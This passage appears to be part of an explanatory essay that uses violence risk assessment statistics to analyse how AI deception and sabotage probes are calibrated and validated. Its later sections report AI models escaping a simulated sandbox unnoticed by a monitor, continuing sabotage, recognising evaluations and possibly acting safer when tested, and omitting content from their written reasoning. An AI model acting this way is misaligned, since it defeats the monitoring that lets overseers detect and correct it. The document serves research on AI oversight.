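| Low | 50 | 5 (10%) | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Middle | 30 | 6 (20%) | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| High | 20 | 9 (45%) | 45% | 80% | 67% |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20% | 46% | 20% |

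All three have an AUC of 0.70, because they put the patients in the same order. Only tool A's probabilities match what happened.

The simplest check compares the average prediction with the average outcome. Tool B predicted that 46 patients would be violent and 20 were, so its ratio of expected to observed cases is 2.3. Tool C passes this check, although its probabilities are too low for the safest patients and too high for the riskiest.

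A calibration plot shows that kind of error. It puts predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Tool B's points are all below the diagonal. Tool C's start above it and end below it, because its predictions are too extreme.

To put a number on this, researchers fit the equation

$$\ln\frac{o}{1-o} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

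where $p$ is the predicted risk and $o$ is the observed rate. The calibration slope $b$ should be 1. Tool C's is about 0.5, which means its predictions are twice as spread out as they should be on this scale. Slopes below 1 are common when researchers have fitted a tool to a small sample, since the tool has picked up some chance patterns. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. If it is below zero, the predictions are too high overall.

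The Brier score, which Poldrack used to check the brain-scan predictions, combines calibration with the ability to tell people apart. For patients in groups of size $n_k$, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first part is calibration error. The second part gets smaller as the groups' rates move towards 0% and 100%. Tool A scores 0.143, tool C 0.154 and tool B 0.214. Giving every patient a 20% risk would score 0.160, so a hospital would get better probabilities that way than by using tool B.

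A Brier score can mislead without that comparison. In *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014) followed 206 men in Zurich for seven years after their release. The VRAG had an AUC of 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.18, which the researchers took as a sign of good overall performance. But 18% of the men had a new charge or conviction for violence, and predicting 18% for everyone would have scored better, at about 0.147. The researchers did find the calibration poor, with an average error of 21 percentage points per risk category.

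Rare outcomes make the problem worse, because a tool can get a low Brier score without telling cases apart. *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2018) presents FoVOx, a tool for Swedish forensic patients. Its Brier score over two years was 0.088, compared with 0.099 for giving everyone the average risk and 0.111 for giving everyone zero. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a monitor that always gave a probability of zero would have a Brier score of 0.0001 but would never catch a deceptive response.

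### The same score in different places

Published risk estimates vary enormously between samples, even when the score is the same.

| Tool and score | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, score of 2 | 3% | 20% |
| VRAG, category 7 of 9 | 29% | 80% |
| VRAG-R, category 9 of 9 | 19% | 80% |

The Static-99R predicts sexual reoffending from facts such as age and past offences. Helmus and Thornton (2015), in *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items*, report reoffending rates for a score of 2, including 3% in one sample and 20% in another, and conclude that these figures have "thoroughly undermined" the idea of one reoffending rate per score. The tool's makers now offer several sets of rates, and an assessor has to decide which fits the person. That choice could matter more than the score, because switching a man from the 3% sample to the 20%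 sample multiplies his estimated risk by almost seven, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about him.

The VRAG figures come from ten samples that Rossegger and colleagues compared. Follow-ups lasted from one year to about seven, and some studies counted charges while others counted only convictions. The samples at the two extremes both counted convictions over about five years, so these differences can't explain the gap between them. Small group sizes may explain part of it. In the sample with the 80% rate, nobody in category 8 reoffended and everybody in category 9 did, so those groups were probably tiny.

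The VRAG-R is a revised version of the VRAG. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) tested it on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The AUC for violence within five years was 0.71. The published rates implied that about 101 of the 383 people would be violent, 4.6 times the 22 who had a new conviction for violence. In the top category, the published rate was 80%, but the observed rate was 19% (5 of 27 people).

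Review boards may account for some of that gap by preventing violence, since they decide when such patients leave hospital and can supervise them afterwards. Whatever the cause, a board that took the 80% literally would have kept many people in hospital who were unlikely to be convicted of violence after release.

Ranking accuracy varies much less between places. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from seven countries. The pooled AUC for violence was 0.72, and results varied between the studies of violence no more than chance would explain. The researchers had also planned to combine calibration results, but too few studies reported them. The evidence for using the VRAG-R to rank people by risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the percentages in its table.

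### Correcting the probabilities

Researchers can often repair calibration without rebuilding the tool. OxRec, which predicts violent reoffending after prison, was developed in Sweden. It adds up a person's weighted risk factors to get a total $L$, then computes

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\exp(L)}$$

where $S$ is the chance that someone with a total of zero won't reoffend violently. For two years in Sweden, $S$ is 0.6775.

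Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tried OxRec on 9,072 people leaving Dutch prisons. It predicted too much violence, because 16% of the Dutch group reoffended violently within two years, compared with 21% in Sweden. The researchers kept the weights of the risk factors but raised $S$ to 0.7810 and multiplied $L$ by 0.7644, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. They also made a small adjustment for a missing item. The formulas give these two-year risks:

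| Total $L$ | Swedish formula | Dutch formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

Nobody changes places in the ranking, but a person with a total of 1 goes from probably reoffending to probably not.

In England, by contrast, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* that the actual risk was two to three times the prediction, although the AUC was 0.71. The main reason was probably that the English study counted people whom the police suspected of violence, while the Swedish one had counted only convictions. Recalibration fixed most of the error, but in both countries the researchers seem to have checked the new formula on the same people they had used to adjust it, which almost guaranteed a good fit. A new group of prisoners would be a better test.

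*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested FoVOx in this way, applying the original formula to 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. At 12 months the slope was 0.83 and the intercept was −0.26, which means the actual odds of violence were about 23% lower than predicted. At 24 months the slope was 0.95 and the intercept was 0.20, so the formula slightly underpredicted violence.

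Those results show good calibration, but they don't make FoVOx a good flag. At a 20% risk threshold, it flagged only 2% of the patients who were violent within 12 months, because it gave very few people a risk that high. A tool that assigned everyone the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would flag nobody at any threshold above that rate.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

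In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that actuarial estimates were too imprecise to use on individuals. They calculated margins of error for the VRAG and the Static-99 with Wilson's formula, which gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ observed in $n$ people:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

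In the sample used to develop the VRAG, about 74 men were in category 7, and 55% of them reoffended violently. The formula gives an interval of 44% to 66% for the group. Hart, Michie and Cooke set $n$ to 1 to get an interval for one individual. For a man in category 7, that interval runs from 7% to 96%, which would make the estimate almost useless in court.

Statisticians objected to that step, including Mossman and Sellke in a letter the same year and Imrey and Dawid in a 2015 commentary. The formula measures how much a proportion might be off because researchers observed only $n$ people. The 55% came from 74 men, and a study of one man could only have produced 0% or 100%. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but with $n$ set to 1 the formula gives an interval from 5% to 95%. The interval is that wide because a single toss is unpredictable, even though the probability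 is known exactly.

Hanson and Howard added in 2010 that such intervals can't be used to judge a tool, because they are about as wide for a good tool as for a bad one. A court also has to decide about the man in front of it. If it rejects the 55%, it has to use the base rate or somebody's opinion, and neither has a narrower margin of error.

The criticism of the calculation seems right, but there are better reasons to distrust a precise figure for one person. Helmus and Thornton point out that a confidence interval measures how well researchers know a group's average, not how alike its members are. Two men can get the same score from completely different items. If half the men in category 7 had a 20% risk and half had a 90% risk, a tool that gave them all the average of 55% would be perfectly calibrated but wrong about every man. More information about each man could separate the two halves,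 but a larger sample would only confirm the average.

Rates also vary between samples by much more than the interval covers. For category 7, sampling error in the original study gives a range of 44% to 66%, but the rates in other samples ran from 29% to 80%. An assessor who quotes only the first range understates the uncertainty about a person from a different population.

### What a probe's 0.9 means

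Anthropic's 99th-percentile cut-off for feature activations is a rank, so some transcripts would pass it even if the model had never done anything wrong. A rank is enough for some decisions. A team with time to read 100 transcripts a day should read the 100 with the highest scores, whatever the probabilities are. But to decide whether to pause a deployment, the team needs to know in how many of those transcripts the model is likely to have done something wrong.

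Many probes produce something that looks like a probability. A logistic probe converts its score $s$ into $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 2.2 becomes 0.9. Researchers often train such probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The 0.9 is then correct only where half of all cases are harmful.

Adjusting it takes one step. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1 before the probe looked at anything, so the evidence in the activations must have multiplied them by 9. If one case in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, and the probability is

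$$\frac{9}{9+999} \approx 0.9\%$$

In general, if the harmful share is $\pi$ in training and $\pi'$ in use, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For a logistic probe, this is the same as subtracting a constant (6.9 in this example) from every score, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

| Output of probe trained on equal classes | Probability if 1 case in 1,000 is harmful |
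|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

A developer who wanted at least half of the cases at the threshold to be harmful would have to set it at 0.999. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is hard to see on most plots, but here the risk rises from 9% at 0.99 to 50% at 0.999.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmless cases differs between training and use. If the harmless cases in use include fiction about con artists and the training set had none, an output of 0.9 may no longer justify multiplying the odds by 9.

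It also assumes that the probe was calibrated on its training mix, and often it won't be. A probe has thousands of weights, so it can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly. Once it does, doubling all the weights reduces the training loss and pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights limits this, and the researcher chooses its strength. Two probes that rank examples almost identically might therefore give the same activations 0.9 and 0.999.

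A probe's calibration may not hold outside the data used to measure it. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one version of each of five open models on correct answers and another on incorrect answers, then trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The AUCs were at least 0.9997, and the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed rates. With separation that good, nearly all the predictions must have been close to 0 or 1, so the calibration plots could hardly test the probabilities in between. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so a probe that stayed as confident as before would have been wrong almost half the time.

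A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by building a table like the VRAG's from transcripts of real use. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts out of a million and find 10 bad ones. The estimated rate for that band is 5%, whatever number the probe gave. If they read 200 of the next 9,000 and find none, the rate there is probably below 1.5%, but the band could still contain about 135 bad transcripts. The developer would need to redo the table whenever the model or its users changed.

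### Training on a handful of bad examples

Developers may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour they most want to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work when trained with one to ten harmful examples. They used probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark.

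They compared training probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples with training on the same few harmful examples plus many harmless ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). The extra harmless examples raised the average AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, and raised their sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 harmful examples, adding harmless ones made almost no difference to the AUC.

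They also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

These results are encouraging about ranking, but the evidence for reliability is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Smith and colleagues doubt that MASK measures real deception. On text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless examples lowered the spam probes' sensitivity by 3.1 points.

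The study also didn't test calibration. Its test sets were half harmful and half harmless, and it measured only AUC and sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate. Several probes used a training weighting that makes the rare class count as much as the common one. A linear probe trained that way on five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones gives outputs that treat spam and ordinary email as equally common, so they need the same correction as the outputs of a probe trained on equal classes.

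A handful of examples also can't show how much a probe misses. If a probe catches all three known cases of sabotage, its true sensitivity could be as low as 37%, because a probe with that sensitivity would still catch all three 5% of the time. By the same calculation, even the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which caught all 37 cases at its loosest threshold, could have a true sensitivity as low as 92%.

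### How many harmless cases a test needs

Harmless examples are plentiful, so developers can measure false alarms much more precisely. If a probe's false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it gives no false alarm in $n$ independent harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $f$, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

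For a rate of 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, or about 63,000 with two.

Turns from the same transcript aren't independent cases, so the developer needs more of them. If each transcript has $m$ turns and false alarms within a transcript have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of turns grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 16 turns per transcript and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4, so the developer would need 120,000 turns instead of 30,000.

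Someone also has to check that the cases are harmless. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, 30,000 responses from ordinary use will contain about three deceptive ones, and a probe that flagged none of the 30,000 would probably have missed them. A developer should therefore read every flagged response before counting it as a false alarm, which is manageable when only a few are flagged.

### The COMPAS dispute

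Calibration can also conflict with the reasonable requirement that a tool make mistakes equally often in different groups. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid compared with people recruited online. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag and checked who had a new charge within two years.

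| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both used accurate figures. ProPublica concluded that it was, because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group reoffended.

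In a 2017 paper, Chouldechova showed why they could both be right. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$FPR = Se \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

where $p$ is the group's base rate. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 61% in both groups. At a base rate of 51%, the false positive rate has to be 40%. At a base rate of 39%, it has to be 25%. No adjustment to the tool can make the PPV, the sensitivity and the false positive rate all equal while the base rates differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for tools that give probabilities instead of flags.

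A court could use a higher threshold for Black defendants until the false positive rates matched. But it would then treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race, and a flag would mean a higher risk for Black defendants than for others. Choosing between equal false positive rates and a single threshold is partly a moral question about who should bear the harm from mistakes, which statistics can't settle.

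The proof also takes the base rates as given. The 51% and 39% are rates of new charges, so some of the difference may come from policing. In that case, COMPAS's PPVs could be nearly equal in the records but unequal in reality.

### One flag across languages, tasks and models

The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses one probe in several settings. Suppose sabotage occurs in one in 1,000 coding sessions and one in 10,000 customer-service chats, and the probe catches 80% of cases in both settings.

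| Developer's choice | Setting | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | Coding | 0.08% | 50% |
| Equal PPV | Customer service | 0.008% | 50% |
| Equal false positive rate | Coding | 0.08% | 50% |
| Equal false positive rate | Customer service | 0.08% | 9% |

If flags only send transcripts to reviewers, the developer should probably aim for equal PPV across coding sessions and chats. Reviewers can then give every flag the same attention, and nobody is wronged if honest coding sessions are flagged more often than honest chats.

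The choice is harder when a flag blocks a user. If requests for help with cyberattacks were ten times as common in one language as in another, a probe with equal PPV and sensitivity in both would block innocent speakers of the first language about ten times as often. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer would have to miss more harmful requests in the first language or block more innocent people in the second.

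Small differences in a probe's false positive rate can also distort comparisons between models when deception is rare. Suppose a probe has a 1% false positive rate and catches 95% of deceptive responses. It would flag 1.009% of responses from a model that deceives in one response in 10,000, and 1.019% from a model that deceives twice as often. If the false positive rate were 1.1% on one model and 1% on the other, that would change the flag rate by about ten times as much as the difference in deception does. A developer who ranked models by how often they were flagged could easily rank the more honest one as worse.

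## Testing a flag outside the setting it was built in

If a probe's false positive rate can differ from one model to the next, a developer has to measure it again wherever the probe will run. Makers of violence risk tools have had the same problem for decades. A tool usually looks best on the cases its makers used to build it. How much worse it does elsewhere depends on the new cases, who scores them, and whether the subjects know they are being assessed.

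### From the development sample to the field

| Kind of test | Cases | Violence example | Probe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the development sample | The ones used to build the tool | Aharoni's hazard ratio for 96 prisoners | A probe's scores on its own training transcripts |
| Internal validation | Others from the same source | Poldrack's ten-part check on the same prisoners | A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest |
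| Independent external validation | New cases that other researchers collect and score | The VRAG in Zurich | An outside team running a developer's probe on new transcripts |
| Field use | Whatever turns up in ordinary work | Parole officers rating people in Iowa | Google's probes in Gemini |

Suppose a hospital puts its most violent patients on Ward 3, and a tool built there gives points for being on Ward 3. The item will pass internal validation, because the patients held back for testing come from the same hospital. It will fail at a hospital where Ward 3 is for people with eating disorders. Field use adds problems that even a good external study can miss. In Iowa, for example, the software may have copied old answers into new assessments.

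Research on probes often doesn't clearly separate the setting a probe was built in from the setting it is tested in. Natarajan and colleagues chose their best single deception probe using 50 examples from each of three datasets that also appeared in the final test. They kept those examples out of the test, but three of the ten test datasets had already influenced the choice of probe. They also report that the instructions used in training explain 70% of a detector's performance. An outside team therefore needs to test the developer's actual probe, since a copy trained with different instructions could behave very differently.

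### Violence tools on new patients

Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies covering 36 tools. For their main estimates, they pooled only independent validations with at least 100 patients. Four tools had enough such validations to pool for violent reoffending.

| Tool | Validations | Range of AUCs | Pooled AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10, the historical items of the HCR-20 | 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
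| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.54–0.69 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) |

These results are modest but fairly steady. For the first three tools, the AUCs varied no more than chance would explain. When the researchers included every study, regardless of size or who ran it, the AUCs for violence ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. Version 3 of the HCR-20 had too few suitable validations to include, so a hospital that adopts it must rely mainly on evidence about its predecessor.

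Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. Their checklist has 20 questions in four areas, and a study that does poorly in any one area is rated high-risk overall. Most studies did poorly on analysis, partly because they hadn't checked calibration. Hospitals therefore had almost no evidence on whether the tools' stated probabilities were right, but the rating doesn't show that the 49 studies' AUCs were too high.

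The only study that reported calibration examined FoVOx, a tool that the review's senior author, Seena Fazel, had helped design. The review's criticism of the other studies is still fair, but people who evaluate risk assessment tools often develop these tools too.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of patients. About 88% of them were men, and all the studies came from high-income countries. Two studies included only women (71 and 45 participants), and they typically found lower AUCs than the mostly male studies.

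### Designers and hired experts

Tools appear more accurate when their designers do the testing. A 2013 meta-analysis of nine common tools, covering 30,165 people, measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a tool flags somebody who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags somebody who doesn't:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{Se/(1-Se)}{FPR/(1-FPR)}$$

The ratio was 6.22 in studies with a designer among the authors and 3.08 in independent studies. If the false positive rate were 30% in both, the designers would report catching 73% of offenders and the independent researchers 57%.

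Some of that gap may have a legitimate cause, since designers know their tools well and may train the raters more carefully than a busy hospital would. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how well it works without its designers there. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest to readers.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether this authorship effect existed. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who co-wrote the VRAG, looked at their own instruments and found no effect. A master's thesis supervised by designers of structured tools found none either. A third review found an effect, but it covered only published studies.

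The side that hires an expert can bias scores too. In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. They told some experts they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores.

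The differences were larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires judgements about things like remorse, than on the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts. A probe's score is even less open to this kind of bias, since it is the same whoever runs the probe. But people still choose the test cases, label them and decide whether a flagged transcript was harmful. A developer's staff could easily judge unclear cases in their model's favour.

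### Google's probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed public study of how well probes work outside the setting they were built in. Their probes detect misuse by users, not Gemini's own dispositions, so a good result gives no evidence that Gemini is safe.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with an attack request hidden among harmless code.

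| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

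The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. Alone, the request averages 4. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than 50 large ones.

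Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution. But, like Anthropic's maximum-activation scores, it produces more false alarms on long text, and one version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues preferred a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Another fix was to let the probe decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

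The preferred probe solved the problem of length, but it still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

This was a demanding test by the standards of the field. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the researchers set each probe's threshold before applying it to the test data. But the same team built the probes and the tests, and it chose its preferred design after comparing test results. It also constructed the long prompts artificially, so real attackers' prompts may look different.

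### New styles, new datasets and new characters

Deception probes can fail after much smaller changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested them on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The AUC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on a wider range of styles had an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983, even on styles they had not been trained on.

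The same paper examined why the original probes were fragile. A single direction in the activations gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but probes that combined at least five directions recovered the signal. Probes had also seemed to get worse as the models got bigger, but training on varied styles fixed them at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. This fix is practical for developers because varied writing is easy to produce. However, these results don't show that the repaired probes would detect a new kind of deception.

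A test on five smaller open models (1 to 9 billion parameters) revealed a worse problem. It used three datasets released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The researcher first recalculated nine of the original study's AUCs from the released scores and matched them exactly, then trained new probes for each small model on one dataset at a time.

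| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset, average for each model | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A different dataset, average of 30 tests | 0.468 |
| Trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging | 0.157 to 0.273 |

Reversing the role-play probes' scores would have given a respectable AUC on sandbagging, but nobody could have known to do this without labelled examples from the new dataset. Format may explain part of the failure, since the role-play data is free-form conversation and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers. A probe could easily learn a pattern in one format that means the opposite in the other.

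These results don't refute the original study, which used a model with 70 billion parameters. The small models also only processed lies that the larger model had written, and a model reading another model's sandbagging presumably has no intention to deceive. But this can't fully explain the results, because *AgentDecept* also ran one model's transcripts through another and got an AUC of 0.979 for falsification.

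Role-play can reverse a probe's scores even on the model researchers built it for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gave models a character to play and compared two conditions, one in which the model wrote its own answers and one in which the researchers supplied them.

| Probe | Model | Model's own answers | Supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou | Gemma 3 27B | 0.982 | 0.201 |
| Cooney | Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.171 |
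| Cundy | Gemma 3 27B | not given here | 0.934 |
| The paper's own | Gemma 3 27B | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| The paper's own | Gemma 4 31B | 0.964 | 0.988 |

The first two rows are probes from earlier research, by Zou and colleagues and by Cooney and colleagues. Both were excellent in one condition and far worse than guessing in the other. Only the paper's own probe never fell below 0.900 across three models and both conditions, though Cundy's probe did slightly better on the supplied answers for Gemma 3. The designers of the paper's probe also designed the test, and the violence literature gives reason to expect flattering results in such cases, so another team should repeat it.

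A monitor that worked on one generation of models can also fail on the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked this in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for one experiment, in which AISI told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

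Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But a developer who had measured the monitor's miss rate on last year's models would have badly underestimated its miss rate on Mythos 5.2.

### People who know they are under assessment

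People in forensic interviews usually know that their answers could affect whether they go home. Daniel's politeness in his interview might be sincere, or he might have worked out what a psychiatrist wants to hear. Psychologists call a deliberate effort to look good "impression management." Some questionnaires try to measure it by asking about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasionally losing your temper. Someone who denies all of them is probably giving overly favorable answers to other questions too.

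Parole decisions suggest that offenders can win release by presenting themselves well. In a 2009 study of 310 men from a Canadian federal prison, Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson found that men with high psychopathy scores were about two and a half times as likely as the others to get conditional release, although they did worse after release. But Mills, Loza and Kroner found in 2003 that offenders' self-reports still predicted reoffending after controlling for impression management. People may exaggerate their virtues without much changing how they rank against one another.

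Assessors have two defences against patients who try to look good in an interview. They can rely on records from before the interview, as the VRAG largely does, since nothing a patient says can change a past conviction. They can also use cut-offs from earlier patients who faced similar interviews. If all patients try to look good to about the same degree, the cut-offs already allow for it.

AI developers can use the first defence by studying transcripts of real use. The second is much weaker for them, because models differ in how often they recognise a test, and newer models tend to do so more often. If a developer sets a threshold using a model that didn't recognise the tests, that threshold may be wrong for the model's successor.

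A model's recognition that a scenario is artificial can also spoil the training of a probe. Suppose all the deceptive examples come from contrived scenarios and all the honest ones from ordinary chat. A probe could reach an AUC of 1 in development just by detecting that the model finds a scenario artificial, and it would be useless in deployment, where few situations are artificial. Developers can avoid this by including honest answers from the same contrived scenarios.

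### How often models recognise tests

Different ways of measuring evaluation awareness give very different figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, summarises AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling when it was rising.

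Written comments can also become more common for ordinary reasons. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and new ways of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Latent awareness shows in a model's internals rather than in its text. Anthropic found it in about 29% of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's behavioural tests. The November 2026 figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. On that measure, cheema reports Anthropic's figures as 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% and the 43% come from different measures, so they don't show how much awareness grew between April and November.

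*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports the highest figure. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is a much weaker criterion than acting on it, which may explain most of the gap between 96% and 43%.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

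Future counts may be harder to make from text. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also recognize that it is being tested without writing that down.

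### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A high rate of awareness matters only if the model behaves differently because of it. If a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, and misbehaves at rate $q$ when it recognises one and $r$ when it doesn't, the rate that testers observe is

$$aq + (1-a)r$$

Suppose $q$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%. Testers would see misbehaviour in 6.1% of tests with $a$ at 43%, and in 1.4% with $a$ at 96%. The model would look more than four times safer, although its behaviour in situations it took to be real hadn't changed. If $q$ and $r$ were equal, awareness would make no difference. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published the share of transcripts with awareness but little or nothing about the direction or size of its effect.

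AISI has the same difficulty with its own results. In one set of tests, models took over research tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution partly because models are increasingly aware of being tested. Opus 4.7 may have been less inclined to sabotage, or it may have been better at recognizing the test.

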